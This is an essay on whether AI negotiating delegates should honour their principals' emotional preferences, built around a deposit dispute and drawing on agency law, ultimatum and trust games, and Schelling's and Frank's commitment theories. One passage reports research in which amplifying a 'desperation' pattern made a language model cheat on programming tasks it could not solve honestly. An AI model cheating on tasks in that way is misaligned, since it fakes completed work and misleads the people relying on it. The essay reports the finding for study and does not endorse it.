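# Should AI Agents Act on the Emotional Preferences of the People They Represent?

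## What it means to delegate a decision you have feelings about

An AI delegate is an agent that bargains, buys or settles disputes for a person and can commit that person to the result. Some companies already use them. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* notes that agents built by the firm Pactum negotiate with human vendors on behalf of Walmart. Individuals are starting to use them for refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales.

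People have feelings about many of the decisions they delegate. A customer is angry with a company that overcharged her. A shop owner wants to stay with the supplier who helped him through a bad year, although a rival charges less. A delegate can consider such feelings when it decides what to accept, or it can ignore them and seek the best material result. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have studied parts of this choice, mostly with human representatives in mind.

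### Principals, delegates and mandates

The basic vocabulary comes from the law of agency, which applies when one person acts for another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a standard summary of the American rules, defines agency as a relationship in which a "principal" and an "agent" agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Since "agent" now also commonly means an AI system that takes actions, "delegate" is a clearer word for whoever acts for the principal, human or machine.

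A delegate's mandate is the instructions and limits within which it may bind its principal. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. For software, the mandate can be just a few numbers. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), a benchmark of AI negotiators, gives each delegate two thresholds. If someone selling a bicycle sets them at $500 and $400, the delegate may accept $500 or more without asking, must check with the seller before accepting anything from $400 up to $500, and must never accept less than $400. In a tenth of the benchmark's scenarios, no deal fits the mandate, so the delegate must walk away to do its job.

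Such a mandate doesn't record why the principal chose the numbers. The $400 might be what another buyer has already offered, or it might be the least the seller could take without feeling cheated. In the second case, the number reflects an emotional preference, meaning a preference that rests on an emotion. Other examples are refusing an insulting offer and staying with the old supplier at a higher price.

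### The ultimatum game

Economists model the insulting offer with the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced in 1982. One player, the proposer, makes a single, final offer of how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept the split or reject it, in which case both get nothing.

We can predict how players who care only about their own money will behave by working backward from the last move. If the sum is $10, a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, so they accept any amount above zero. The proposer can work this out and offers one cent. But real responders often turn down low offers. A responder's minimum acceptable offer is the smallest share they will take, which is one cent for a player who cares only about money but considerably more for many people.

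People who reject free money can be rational under game theory. Güth has said that game theory is wrong, but Eric van Damme disagrees with him in van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014), *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*. Game theory assumes that players rank the possible outcomes and act consistently on their ranking. Its axioms don't require players to rank outcomes by their own cash. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the field, added that requirement to keep their problem manageable. A responder who would rather both players get nothing than take $1 against the proposer's $9 acts consistently by rejecting the offer. Whether this is a good preference to have, or to act on for somebody else, is a separate question.

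### A dispute over a deposit

A tenant moves out of a flat and asks for her $1,000 deposit. The landlord says she ruined the kitchen floor, and she says it was already damaged when she moved in. If they do not settle, the costs of the dispute will use up the whole deposit. The landlord makes a final offer of $200 for her and $800 for him. The tenant is furious. Should the AI delegate negotiating for her accept?

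This is an ultimatum game with a pot of $1,000. In a real deposit dispute, a judge might award the tenant some or all of the money, and other tenants might hear how the landlord behaves. Here we assume that the offer is final, the two will never deal with each other again, and nobody else is watching, so the tenant's only reason to refuse the $200 is anger and whatever lies behind it.

Assume too that she told the delegate only to get back what it could, and that she wrote this before she saw the offer. Her mandate then doesn't settle whether the delegate should accept. If she had told it never to go below $400, it would have to refuse, and if she had told it to take anything over $100, it could accept.

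### Four things called emotion

Asking whether the delegate should "be emotional" here gets nowhere, because the word covers at least four things:

- a felt state: the tenant's fury, with the pounding heart that goes with it;
- an outward expression: her scowl, or the email in capital letters;
- a preference that rests on the feeling: she would rather get nothing than take $200 from this man;
- a policy adopted because of the feeling: from now on she refuses any offer below 40% from someone who has lied to her.

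In the tenant these arrive together. They can also come apart, and there is some experimental evidence of this.

Anger can influence a negotiation even when it is produced on cue. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an online ultimatum game over one dollar in which the responder could send a written demand and a short video before the proposer made an offer. The responder was in fact an actress trained to show either an angry or a neutral face, and she had not yet received an offer that could have insulted her. When she demanded 70% of the money, proposers offered more on average if she looked angry. When she demanded 50%, which was believable anyway, her expression made no difference.

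People can also reject unfair offers without the bodily arousal that usually goes with rejection. Civai, Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2010), in *Are irrational reactions to unfairness truly emotionally-driven?*, had 34 volunteers respond to splits of €10, sometimes for themselves and sometimes on behalf of the next participant. They rejected about as often in both roles, 36% of offers for themselves and 38% for the other person. Their skin conductance, a measure of arousal taken from sweat on the fingers, rose when they were about to reject the lowest offers for themselves, but not when they did the same for someone else. The volunteers were in effect human delegates who turned down bad offers for a stranger in a fairly calm state, although they still rated a €1 offer to the other person as unpleasant, only less so than a €1 offer to themselves.

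The policy people give a delegate may differ from how they would act themselves. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four studies in which participants made fairer decisions in ultimatum and negotiation tasks when they acted through an agent than when they dealt with the other side directly.

A machine can act on an emotional preference without feeling anything. If the tenant is angry and therefore won't accept less than $400, a few lines of code could carry out that preference by rejecting every lower offer, including the landlord's $200.

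Large language models are a harder case than a few lines of code, but the conclusion is the same. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal patterns of activity that correspond to 171 emotion concepts and affect its behavior. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model cheated more often on programming tasks it could not solve honestly. Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" and adds that the findings do not show whether the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions even the functional label, because the patterns alter the model's output without the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in living creatures. This disagreement does not affect the deposit dispute. If a model did have feelings, they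 would be its own and not the tenant's, and it would still have to decide what to do about hers.

People do not seem to find a machine's refusal improper, either. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked a representative sample of about 1,500 Americans how socially appropriate it is to reject various offers in the ultimatum game. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so their ratings reflect what they thought the shared norm was. The researchers found no significant difference between rejections by a language model acting for a human and rejections by the human in person, though they had expected the model's to be rated less appropriate.

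### What an emotion-free delegate leaves out

An emotion-free delegate pursues only its principal's material gain and leaves her emotional preferences out of its objective. For any outcome *x*, let *m*(*x*) be its material value to the principal, including money and things she could put a price on, such as time. Let *e*(*x*) be the amount her emotions add to or subtract from her valuation. The principal ranks outcomes by *m*(*x*) + *e*(*x*), while the emotion-free delegate chooses the outcome with the largest *m*(*x*) that its mandate allows.

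For the tenant, accepting has a material value of $200 and refusing has a material value of zero. Suppose that taking the landlord's $200 galls her so much that she would give up $300 to avoid it. By her own ranking, accepting comes out at 200 − 300 = −100, which is worse than nothing, and she refuses. The emotion-free delegate compares 200 with 0 and accepts. (Putting a dollar figure on fury is a simplification, and some people would say it already misdescribes what the fury is about.)

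The definition only rules out treating the tenant's fury as a reason, in itself, to turn down money. An emotion-free delegate can still send the landlord an angry email if angry emails bring in money, predict his temper and plan around it, and refuse a low offer when refusing will bring a material gain later. It also has to respect an explicit floor in its mandate, even one that the tenant set in anger, because the floor limits what it may do regardless of its objective.

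### The argument for discarding emotional preferences

The case for building delegates this way has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A delegate should serve its principal's good.
2. Anger makes people refuse outcomes that are better for them than the alternative.
3. Whatever useful work emotions do, a delegate can do by other means (the replacement claim).
4. So a delegate should leave its principal's emotional preferences out of its objective.

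The law of agency supports the opening premise. According to the American Law Institute, an agent must act "loyally for the principal's benefit". Most people would also think well of a lawyer who talked an enraged client out of a lawsuit that could only lose money.

The deposit dispute is meant to be a plain example of the premise about anger. The tenant can have $200 or nothing. If a friend described the same choice about somebody else's deposit, she might well say to take the money.

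The replacement claim is meant to answer the objection that anger is sometimes useful. A tenant with a known temper, for example, may get better offers. Defenders of the emotion-free delegate can reply that anger is only a tool and that the delegate has better ones. It could get the same offers by announcing in advance the least it will accept and arranging to pay a penalty if it accepts less. If the tenant's anger is a sign that the landlord is lying about the floor, the delegate can check the photographs from the day she moved in.

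Some evidence also suggests that taking people out of the bargaining raises gains. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared three kinds of AI help in a multi-party negotiation: an advisor, a coach, and a delegate that acted on its own. The delegate produced the largest gains. The paper cites earlier work in which human traders followed fairness norms that reduced the total to be shared, but adds that those norms may help sustain cooperation and trust.

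### The argument for keeping them

The opposing case consists of three claims, each meant as a reason to keep emotional preferences even if the other two are wrong.

The strategic claim is that a person's emotions get them better terms because others anticipate those emotions. Suppose the landlord knows the tenant will refuse anything below $400. If he offers $200, he ends up with nothing, so he offers $400 and keeps $600. If he knows he faces a delegate without emotions, which accepts anything above zero, he offers $1 and keeps $999. Her temper therefore gains her $399 when he judges it correctly, though it costs her $200 if he misjudges it and offers only that much. The benefit depends on what the landlord expects before he makes his offer. Once he has offered $200, refusing brings her no money, so anyone who relies on the strategic claim has to explain why the delegate should still refuse.

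According to the evaluative claim, emotions carry information about what matters to a person that a list of material goals omits. When the tenant set up her delegate, she mentioned the money but not that she minds being called a liar or that she does not want to reward a landlord who counts on tenants giving up. She may not have known how much she minded until the offer arrived. In her anger, she sees his conduct as a wrong done to her, beyond the $800. If she is right, it is no longer obvious that $200 and a signature are better for her than nothing, and the premise that anger made her refuse the better outcome still needs an argument.

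According to the authority claim, the principal, not the delegate, should decide whether an emotional preference counts, even if her anger is unwise or ill informed. If a customer gives $200 to a charity that her bank manager thinks useless, the bank still has to make the transfer. Many people seem to want this kind of control. In *Choose Your Agent*, 44% of participants preferred the advisor and only 19% the delegate, although the delegate got better results. The paper tentatively suggests that losing the decision itself may have put them off. What people prefer does not settle what they are entitled to, but the American Law Institute also supports the authority claim. Its rule is that an agent must comply with "all lawful instructions" from the principal, with no exception for instructions given in anger. So if the tenant writes back that she would sooner see the money burn, her delegate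 has one duty that seems to favour taking the $200 and another that requires it to refuse.

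## How anger and loyalty can make threats and promises credible

The strategic claim holds only if the landlord believes the tenant's threat to refuse, and he has reason to doubt it because refusing would cost her money. A promise can be doubted for the same reason. Suppose a shop owner asks his supplier for credit in a bad year and promises to stay with her afterwards. When business recovers and a rival offers a lower price, keeping the promise will cost him money, and the supplier can foresee this before she gives him credit.

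In what game theorists call the commitment problem, a person would gain now if others believed she would do something later, but they know that when the time comes she will be better off not doing it.

### Schelling on binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one of his examples, a man wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would go higher, so she has no reason to believe him if he insists on that price. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet and cannot undo it does best to sell for $16,000. The buyer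 has gained by making some of his own options worse. Schelling allows one exception, in which anger could defeat the commitment if the trick enraged the seller so much that she kept the house out of spite.

The tenant doesn't want to carry out her threat, before or after the offer. She only wants the landlord to believe that she would, and if he does, she never has to. Schelling lists several ways to make the threat believable. She could stake her reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out. She could also pretend to want revenge so badly that she no longer cares what she loses, but he notes that this option "is probably most readily available to the truly revengeful". For example, a man who knocks on a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

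For promises, Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but he would have no reason to keep quiet once free, so both men may search desperately for a way to make the promise binding. The prisoner can give the kidnapper material for blackmail by confessing something shameful he has done, or, if he has nothing to confess, he might have to do something shameful on the spot.

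Commitment is also dangerous, because it works only if the other side sees it in time, and both sides can try it. If the tenant has bound herself to take no less than $400 and the landlord has bound himself to pay no more than $300, they lose the whole $1,000, although both would have preferred many possible settlements to that outcome. Once a threat has failed, both parties would like to find a way out of it. If the landlord expects to find one, the threat won't sway him in the first place. So the tenant's temper would be of little use to her if he could talk her out of it over the phone.

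In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it confirmed repeatedly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, published in 1960 and again in 1980. In that book, Schelling (1980) adds that a reputation for often losing self-control can be a strategic advantage, because threats of punishment do not deter someone who cannot control himself. His evidence for this was thin. He had heard that patients in mental hospitals seemed to cultivate such reputations, and this reminded him of his own children.

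### Emotions as guarantors

Schelling was writing about tactics, but Reed and DeScioli remark that he also accidentally invented a theory of what emotions are for, which other economists developed decades later.

Jack Hirshleifer (1987) argued in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* that emotions can back threats and promises the way a guarantor backs a debt. He distinguished affections, such as love, which do not depend on how the other person behaves, from passions, such as anger and gratitude, which do. Anger suits a threat because it is conditional. A decent offer from the landlord does not provoke it, so he has a reason to make one.

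Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, starts with blushing. Blushing can expose a lie, which is embarrassing at the time, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where people have to trust each other. Frank models which tastes would emerge if their purpose were to solve problems of this kind, and finds that they are very different from the ones economists usually assume.

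Frank developed the argument in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. According to Collins's summary, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), guilt holds people back when cool calculation favors cheating, and anger drives them to punish a cheat when calculation favors letting the matter go. Frank argues that even people who can see that a good reputation will benefit them need guilt, because people give too much weight to the present. The gain from cheating comes today and the damage to one's reputation comes later. Guilt also comes today, so it can offset the temptation when foresight fails. On this view, evolution left human impatience in place and added guilt to counter it.

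Love and loyalty can similarly make promises credible over longer periods. An article in the magazine Prospect describes a female animal that leaves a wounded mate for a healthy one. Her choice is sensible but seems heartless to people. People's feelings usually stop them from doing the same, which keeps couples together in bad times and benefits them in the long run. Someone who would leave as soon as a better partner came along is a poor choice to have children with, however honest they are about their intentions.

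Economists model this kind of promise with the trust game. *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) uses a small version. The trustor has €3 and can keep it or send it to the trustee. If she sends it, the sum doubles to €6, and the trustee decides whether to return nothing, €2, €4 or all of it. A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, so the trustor keeps her €3 and the trustee gets nothing. If the trustee can commit to returning €4, the trustor will send the money, and she ends with €4 and he ends with €2. Guilt could supply the commitment. If returning less than €4 would trouble the trustee as much as losing €5, keeping all €6 is worth only €1 to him, so he does better by returning €4 and keeping €2.

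Here the trustee's conscience makes both players richer. The tenant's anger can only move money from the landlord to her, and when it fails to do that, both of them lose the money. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that when people can choose whom to deal with, trustors will look for a trustee with a conscience, but proposers in an ultimatum game would rather face a responder who seldom rejects. A tenant known for her temper may get more of her deposit back but then have trouble finding another flat.

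### How much anger is worth in the deposit dispute

To see how large the effect of anger could be, we need a formula for the tenant's preferences. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple one in 1999, which Akdeniz and van Veelen apply to the ultimatum game. In it, a person values her own money but dislikes having less than the other player. (She may also dislike having more, which doesn't arise here.)

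Let *x* be the tenant's share of the $1,000. The landlord gets 1000 − *x*, so he is ahead of her by 1000 − 2*x*. As long as she gets no more than half, her utility from accepting is

*U* = *x* − *a*(1000 − 2*x*)

where *a* measures how much she minds each dollar of his lead. If she refuses, both get nothing, neither is ahead, and *U* = 0. She is therefore willing to accept when

*x* − *a*(1000 − 2*x*) ≥ 0

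*x*(1 + 2*a*) ≥ 1000*a*

*x* ≥ 1000*a*/(1 + 2*a*)

The last expression is her minimum acceptable offer. It is zero when *a* = 0, which describes a tenant who cares only about money. When *a* = 1, it is about $333. The landlord's $200 offer would then be worth 200 − 600 = −400 to her, so she refuses. The tenant who would give up $300 to avoid taking that offer has *a* = 0.5 and a minimum of $250. A minimum of $400 requires *a* = 2. The minimum stays below $500 however large *a* becomes, because she doesn't resent an equal split.

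This formula is a crude model of anger. It includes only the two sums of money, not whether the landlord lied about the floor. A real tenant who thinks the whole deposit is hers might also turn down $500. But the formula gives her a definite minimum, which is enough to work out how a landlord would respond.

If he knows that *a* = 1, he offers $333 and keeps $667. If he knows that *a* = 0, he offers her a dollar or less.

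### When the landlord cannot tell who is angry

Now suppose that he can't see what kind of tenant he is facing. He believes that a share *p* of tenants are angry, with *a* = 1, and that the rest will accept anything. He has two offers worth considering. With $333 he is sure of a settlement and keeps $667. With almost nothing, he keeps nearly the whole $1,000 if the tenant is one of the accepting kind, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, and otherwise gets nothing. The higher offer is at least as good for him if

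667 ≥ 1000(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be at least one third.

| Share of angry tenants | Landlord's average take from offering $333 | Average take from offering almost nothing | His offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $667 | $500 | $333 |
| 40% | $667 | $600 | $333 |
| 30% | $667 | $700 | almost nothing |
| 10% | $667 | $900 | almost nothing |

The threshold is higher for angrier tenants. It always equals their minimum acceptable offer as a fraction of the pot, so if the angry tenants hold out for $400 of a $1,000 pot, they must make up 40% of all tenants before a landlord will pay it.

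Above the threshold, emotion-free tenants also get $333, because enough other tenants are angry. They are better off than angry tenants, since an offer of exactly $333 leaves an angry tenant no happier than no deal (her *U* is zero), while an emotion-free tenant gets the full value of the money. Below the threshold, the angry tenant gets nothing and the emotion-free tenant gets a dollar. So as long as the landlord can't tell them apart, no individual tenant earns more money by being angry, and each might as well send an emotion-free delegate.

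If enough angry tenants switch to emotion-free delegates, all the tenants lose. If 40 of 100 tenants are angry and six of them switch, 34 remain and the landlords still offer $333. When a seventh switches, the offers fall to almost nothing, and so does the tenants' combined total, which had been about $33,300. The landlords hardly gain at first. Their total rises from about $66,700 to about $67,000, because the 33 tenants who are still angry refuse the new offers and their deposits are lost to legal costs. The landlords get the rest of the money only as those tenants give up too.

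This illustration rests on strong assumptions. The landlord makes one final offer, cares only about his average profit, and knows *p*. There are two kinds of tenant, and an angry one accepts when she is exactly indifferent. If tenants had many degrees of temper, offers could fall in several smaller steps. The landlord also has to learn that tenants have changed, and until he does, they can still benefit from their old reputation. But the example shows that an individual tenant earns more from anger only if the landlord can tell that she has it, in which case she gets $333 and her emotion-free neighbor gets $1.

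### Can people read each other's intentions?

Frank's theory depends on people being able to detect each other's emotions. He tested this in 1993 with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Strangers talked for half an hour, then made their choices in private and predicted each other's. They identified defectors more accurately than they would have by guessing, but made many mistakes.

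Reed and DeScioli report a related experiment in which they filmed players talking before a prisoner's dilemma and coded their facial muscles. Players who smiled more cooperated more. This was true whether or not the smiles involved the muscle around the eye, which is usually a sign of real feeling. But people who received more smiles were not clearly more likely to cooperate themselves. They may have doubted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to take advantage. Other studies have found that people do cooperate more with partners who smile at them.

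So a person's face gives some information about what they will do. But a landlord learns much less from an email than from half an hour of conversation, and willingness to cooperate differs from willingness to lose $200 out of anger. For threats, the evidence that people can tell who means them is weaker than the theory requires.

### Feigned anger

Anger stops being a useful signal if anyone can fake it. Frank replies that emotions are hard to fake. Collins doubts this, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. He argues that if cheats fail only because people eventually find them out, then reputation explains what Frank attributes to emotion.

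Early bargaining experiments seemed to show that faking anger works. In studies by Gerben van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead in 2004, participants negotiating with a computer program conceded more when its scripted messages were angry. Jang and Bottom review this work in *Tactical Anger in Negotiation* and offer an explanation that fits Schelling's: people give in because they think an angry opponent has reached his limit. They do not give in when they have a good alternative to the deal or think the anger is insincere.

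The quality of the acting also matters. In 2013, Stéphane Côté, Ivana Hideg and van Kleef compared two kinds of acting with showing no emotion. When negotiators only put on an angry face, their opponents trusted them less and demanded more. When negotiators worked themselves up until they felt some of the anger, their opponents saw them as tough and demanded less. This supports Frank's argument, because it suggests that people look angry most convincingly when they are angry. But Reed and DeScioli's actress used a trained scowl, and it also worked, at least for her larger demand.

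Jang and Bottom make a more basic criticism of how these studies are designed. Of the 142 studies in a published review, 85% used actors, programs or imagined scenarios for one side of the negotiation, only 6% tied participants' pay directly to the bargain they struck, and only a fifth examined anything that happened afterwards. When points are worth no money, participants lose little by conceding them to get away from an unpleasant opponent.

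They therefore ran a negotiation over a software contract between real pairs, with cash at stake. Some buyers were told to send angry messages and others to stay neutral, and they could earn up to $2.50 extra for doing it convincingly. The angry buyers won no more concessions than the neutral ones. After the deal, the seller chose in private how much of his own money to spend on making the software good. The instruction to be angry did not clearly reduce this spending. But sellers who perceived more anger thought the buyer had less goodwill, and sellers who thought so spent less. This pattern is a correlation, and the buyers who sounded angriest may have differed in other ways. Even so, it suggests that anger may lead the other side to do worse work after the deal, which one-shot experiments cannot measure.

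Even for money, many of the buyers did not manage to sound angry at all. Of the 37, 11 earned no bonus, compared with 3 of 28 in the neutral group. In a follow-up, Jang and Bottom asked 125 students to choose between imaginary negotiations that differed in tone and payoff. Judging by those choices, having to send an angry message was as bad as losing about 27,000 points, when the negotiation could yield at most 15,000. This gives Frank a partial answer to Collins. Most people do find it hard to fake anger, but because it makes them uncomfortable, not because the face is difficult to move. An actor or a program may not feel that discomfort.

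### Would such emotions survive?

People with a real temper lose some deals that people who only pretend to have one would keep, so it isn't obvious why evolution would have left us with real tempers. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to study this question in 1992. In their models, players act on their preferences, which may include resentment, but a preference spreads or dies out according to the material gains it brings. *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, shows that when players can observe each other's preferences, evolution can favor ones that depart from material self-interest, because they change how others behave. When players can't observe them, much as the landlord could not tell his tenants apart, populations settle on behavior that would also be an equilibrium among people who care only about material gain.

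Akdeniz and van Veelen reach a similar result for the ultimatum game. If commitment is impossible, simple selection leads to responders who accept any positive amount and proposers who offer next to nothing. Mistakes can raise offers. A tenant who turns down $1 loses only that dollar, while the landlord loses $999, so selection acts more strongly against stingy landlords than against stubborn tenants, and enough stubborn tenants may survive to keep offers up. But they doubt that this explains how people really behave. The model produces offers as generous as those in experiments only if mutation rates are implausibly high or selection is so weak that the model predicts nothing.

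They also reject the idea that people in the ultimatum game act on a general concern for others that evolved elsewhere. Models based on kinship predict a fixed attitude toward a given person, either kind or spiteful, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's formula describes someone who is kind to the same person when ahead and spiteful when behind.

Akdeniz and van Veelen concede a gap in the remaining explanation, commitment. Once a committed type is common, a mutant that only looks committed can do better. They set this problem aside and argue that because people do reject unfair offers and repay trust, some way of committing them to do so must have evolved. This is reasonable if the other explanations fail, but it doesn't explain what stops the mimics from spreading. Frank's answer was that some mimics can survive. If everyone were honest, nobody would bother to check, so cheats would thrive. But if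 nearly everyone cheated, the few honest people would take the trouble to find each other and would profit from it. The population therefore ends up mixed. Applied to anger, this would mean that some tenants are truly angry, others are pretending, and landlords can never be quite sure which are which.

### Binmore's objection and the signaling account

Some critics think Frank got the game theory wrong. In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) argue that his theory relies on what the philosopher David Gauthier called constrained maximization, the idea that rational players can bind themselves to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even though they would do better by defecting. They agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore, who objected in 1994 that games with such players make no consistent mathematical sense.

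Suppose two players get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $5 and the other gets nothing. If they care only about money, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting, and calling one of them "committed" doesn't change that. Now suppose guilt makes betraying a cooperator feel like losing $3. Betrayal is then worth $5 − $3 = $2 to her, which is less than the $3 she gets by cooperating. She is now playing what game theorists call an assurance game, in which the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate and the best reply to defection is to defect. Cooperating with a cooperator therefore doesn't require her to act against her preferences.

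The $333 calculation survives the objection because the angry tenant maximizes her own utility throughout. She wants something besides money, so she is not irrational afterward when she refuses an offer. People are therefore wrong to attach a paradox to the theory, as a 1989 review of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books does when it says that "it is rational before the event to predispose ourselves to be irrational afterward". The same review criticizes Frank for shifting between denying that people seek material benefit and claiming that they get it indirectly. Both ideas are needed to explain the deposit example, but at different points. The tenant isn't thinking of future offers when she refuses, yet her known readiness to refuse brings her better ones.

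Ross and Dumouchel believe that Frank identified a real phenomenon but described it badly. In their view, emotions are social signals rather than inner states, and their meaning depends on conventions that a culture has evolved. A scowl or a show of warmth helps people settle which game they are playing, for example whether a price is a favor between friends or the start of a fight. Emotions can therefore act as commitment devices in assurance games, where each side is willing to cooperate if the other will, but not in prisoner's dilemmas.

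This account fits the actress, whose scowl worked without any fury behind it, but it fits less well with how people behave when nobody is watching. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* describes a game in which rejecting an unfair offer costs the responder her share but leaves the proposer's untouched. Between 30% and 40% of responders rejected anyway, and a similar share did so when the proposer could not learn of it. These refusals make the outcome more unequal, so Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain them either. They do make sense if anger binds people, which it could not do if it switched off whenever refusing was pointless. Ross and Dumouchel could reply that people keep to a convention out of habit, just as they still gesture when talking on the phone.

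## Whether a delegate can commit without feeling anything

The tenant's anger wins her $333 only if the landlord can see it. A delegate that refuses every offer under $333 could make the same commitment without any anger. The replacement claim is strongest in this case, because the anger serves only to make a refusal certain, and Schelling listed using an agent among the ways to bind oneself.

The instruction will raise the landlord's offer only if he knows about it before making the offer, believes that nobody will change it afterwards, and cannot bypass the delegate and bargain directly with the tenant.

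### Hidden instructions

If the landlord doesn't know about the $333 floor, he will offer what he would offer any delegate, which is next to nothing if most delegates accept anything. The economist Michael Katz argued in 1991 that a contract between a principal and a delegate has no commitment value if the other side can't observe it. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, a theoretical paper about a seller who bargains through an intermediary, shows that she does best to pay a simple linear commission if the contract doesn't affect the buyer's expectations. If it does, she can gain substantially by setting a minimum price and paying commission only above it.

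Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested delegation in an ultimatum game. Players handed their decision to a delegate and set the delegate's pay for each possible outcome. When the other side could see these incentives, delegation helped the side that used it. But when the proposer couldn't see them, a responder who used a delegate got a smaller share, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a low offer.

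So a hidden mandate can weaken the bargaining position of the person it is meant to help. A landlord who hears only that "an AI agent will be handling this" may conclude that the tenant's anger no longer matters and lower his offer, even if her delegate has strict orders to refuse a low one.

Proposers in the experiment also gained from delegates, whether they had to use one or chose to. Commitment can't explain this, since a proposer's offer is final anyway. Perhaps responders hesitated to punish a delegate who was only following incentives. But proposers don't always gain from delegating. Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) found in *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* that proposals were significantly higher, and so worse for the proposer, when principals had to hire agents to make them. They attribute the difference from earlier studies partly to the contracts between principals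 and agents and partly to the responder's power to reject.

The tenant could tell the landlord about the floor, but he would have no way to know whether she had actually set one. *Lying about Delegation* examines this problem from the proposer's side. Proposers could make the offer themselves and tell the responder that a third party had made it, and the responder had no way to check.

### Instructions that might change

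In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had a computer enforce commitments, which removed any doubt about whether they would be kept. In their experiment, 288 students in Jena played 16 rounds of a bargaining game over €12, with a new partner each time. If the two players didn't reach a deal, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In the ordinary version, the responder chose a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer couldn't see. In another version, the responder first announced a minimum, and the computer blocked any deal below it.

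By the last round, the hidden minimums averaged about €4, while the announced ones were between €6 and €7. So responders who could bind themselves demanded more than their feelings about fairness alone would have led them to demand. They also earned about €2.30 more than responders who could not. Proposers earned about the same in the last round of both versions. Most of the responders' gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed, because a proposer who can see the minimum doesn't offer too little by mistake. An announced minimum has this advantage over a temper, which the landlord has to guess at.

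Yet responders announced minimums below the €10 that theory predicts, which would have left the proposer with the same €2 he would get without a deal. Chlaß and Miettinen suggest that people respond badly to having their options cut, so a responder who claims too much risks being refused out of resentment. If so, a delegate with no feelings still has to consider the feelings of the person it negotiates with.

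Outside the laboratory, people can usually back down from a commitment if they accept some loss. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders chose both the minimum they would accept and the cost of abandoning it. Proposers conceded more when the cost was high enough to make the minimum credible, but responders often set it too low.

### Going over the delegate's head

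Suppose the landlord phones the tenant and says, "Your software is about to lose us both the deposit. Take the $200." If she can overrule the delegate, she now faces the same choice she would have faced without one. The landlord can foresee that she will give in if she is calm, though she would hang up if she were angry. As long as the landlord can appeal to her, the delegate can hold out only if she is willing to, and she may still need anger for that.

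The same difficulty arises when a mandate requires the delegate to consult the person it represents. In Liu's bicycle example, the delegate had to check with the seller before accepting any offer from $400 up to $500. A buyer who knows this has good reason to offer $400 and wait.

The tenant could give up the power to change her instructions, but this conflicts with the rule that an agent must obey its principal's lawful instructions, including new ones. Schelling's penalty avoids the conflict. She could deposit $400 with a charity on the condition that she forfeits it if she settles for less than $333. She would still be free to accept $200, but doing so would leave her $200 worse off than refusing.

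Firm instructions can also make negotiations more likely to fail. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, found that bargaining was much less efficient when agents did it instead of their principals. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) describes the experiment. Each side had private information about what the deal was worth. A principal talked to an agent for two minutes and set a binding limit, and the agent then went into a room to bargain. Negotiations failed 6% of the time when principals met face to face and roughly 15% of the time when agents bargained for them.

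It made little difference whether the agents earned a fixed fee or a commission. Principals trusted fixed-fee agents less, so they gave them tighter limits, and these limits were the main cause of the failures. When principals and agents could consult four times, the side with the agent won an even larger share. This complicates the case against consultation. Consultation seems to weaken a delegate when the opponent can exploit it, but it also lets the principal correct a limit she set in ignorance.

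### Mandates that the other side can check

Software could make a mandate easier to inspect. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both submit this program, both get $3, and neither can gain by switching. If one player switched to a program that always defects, the programs would no longer match, so both would defect and she would get $1.

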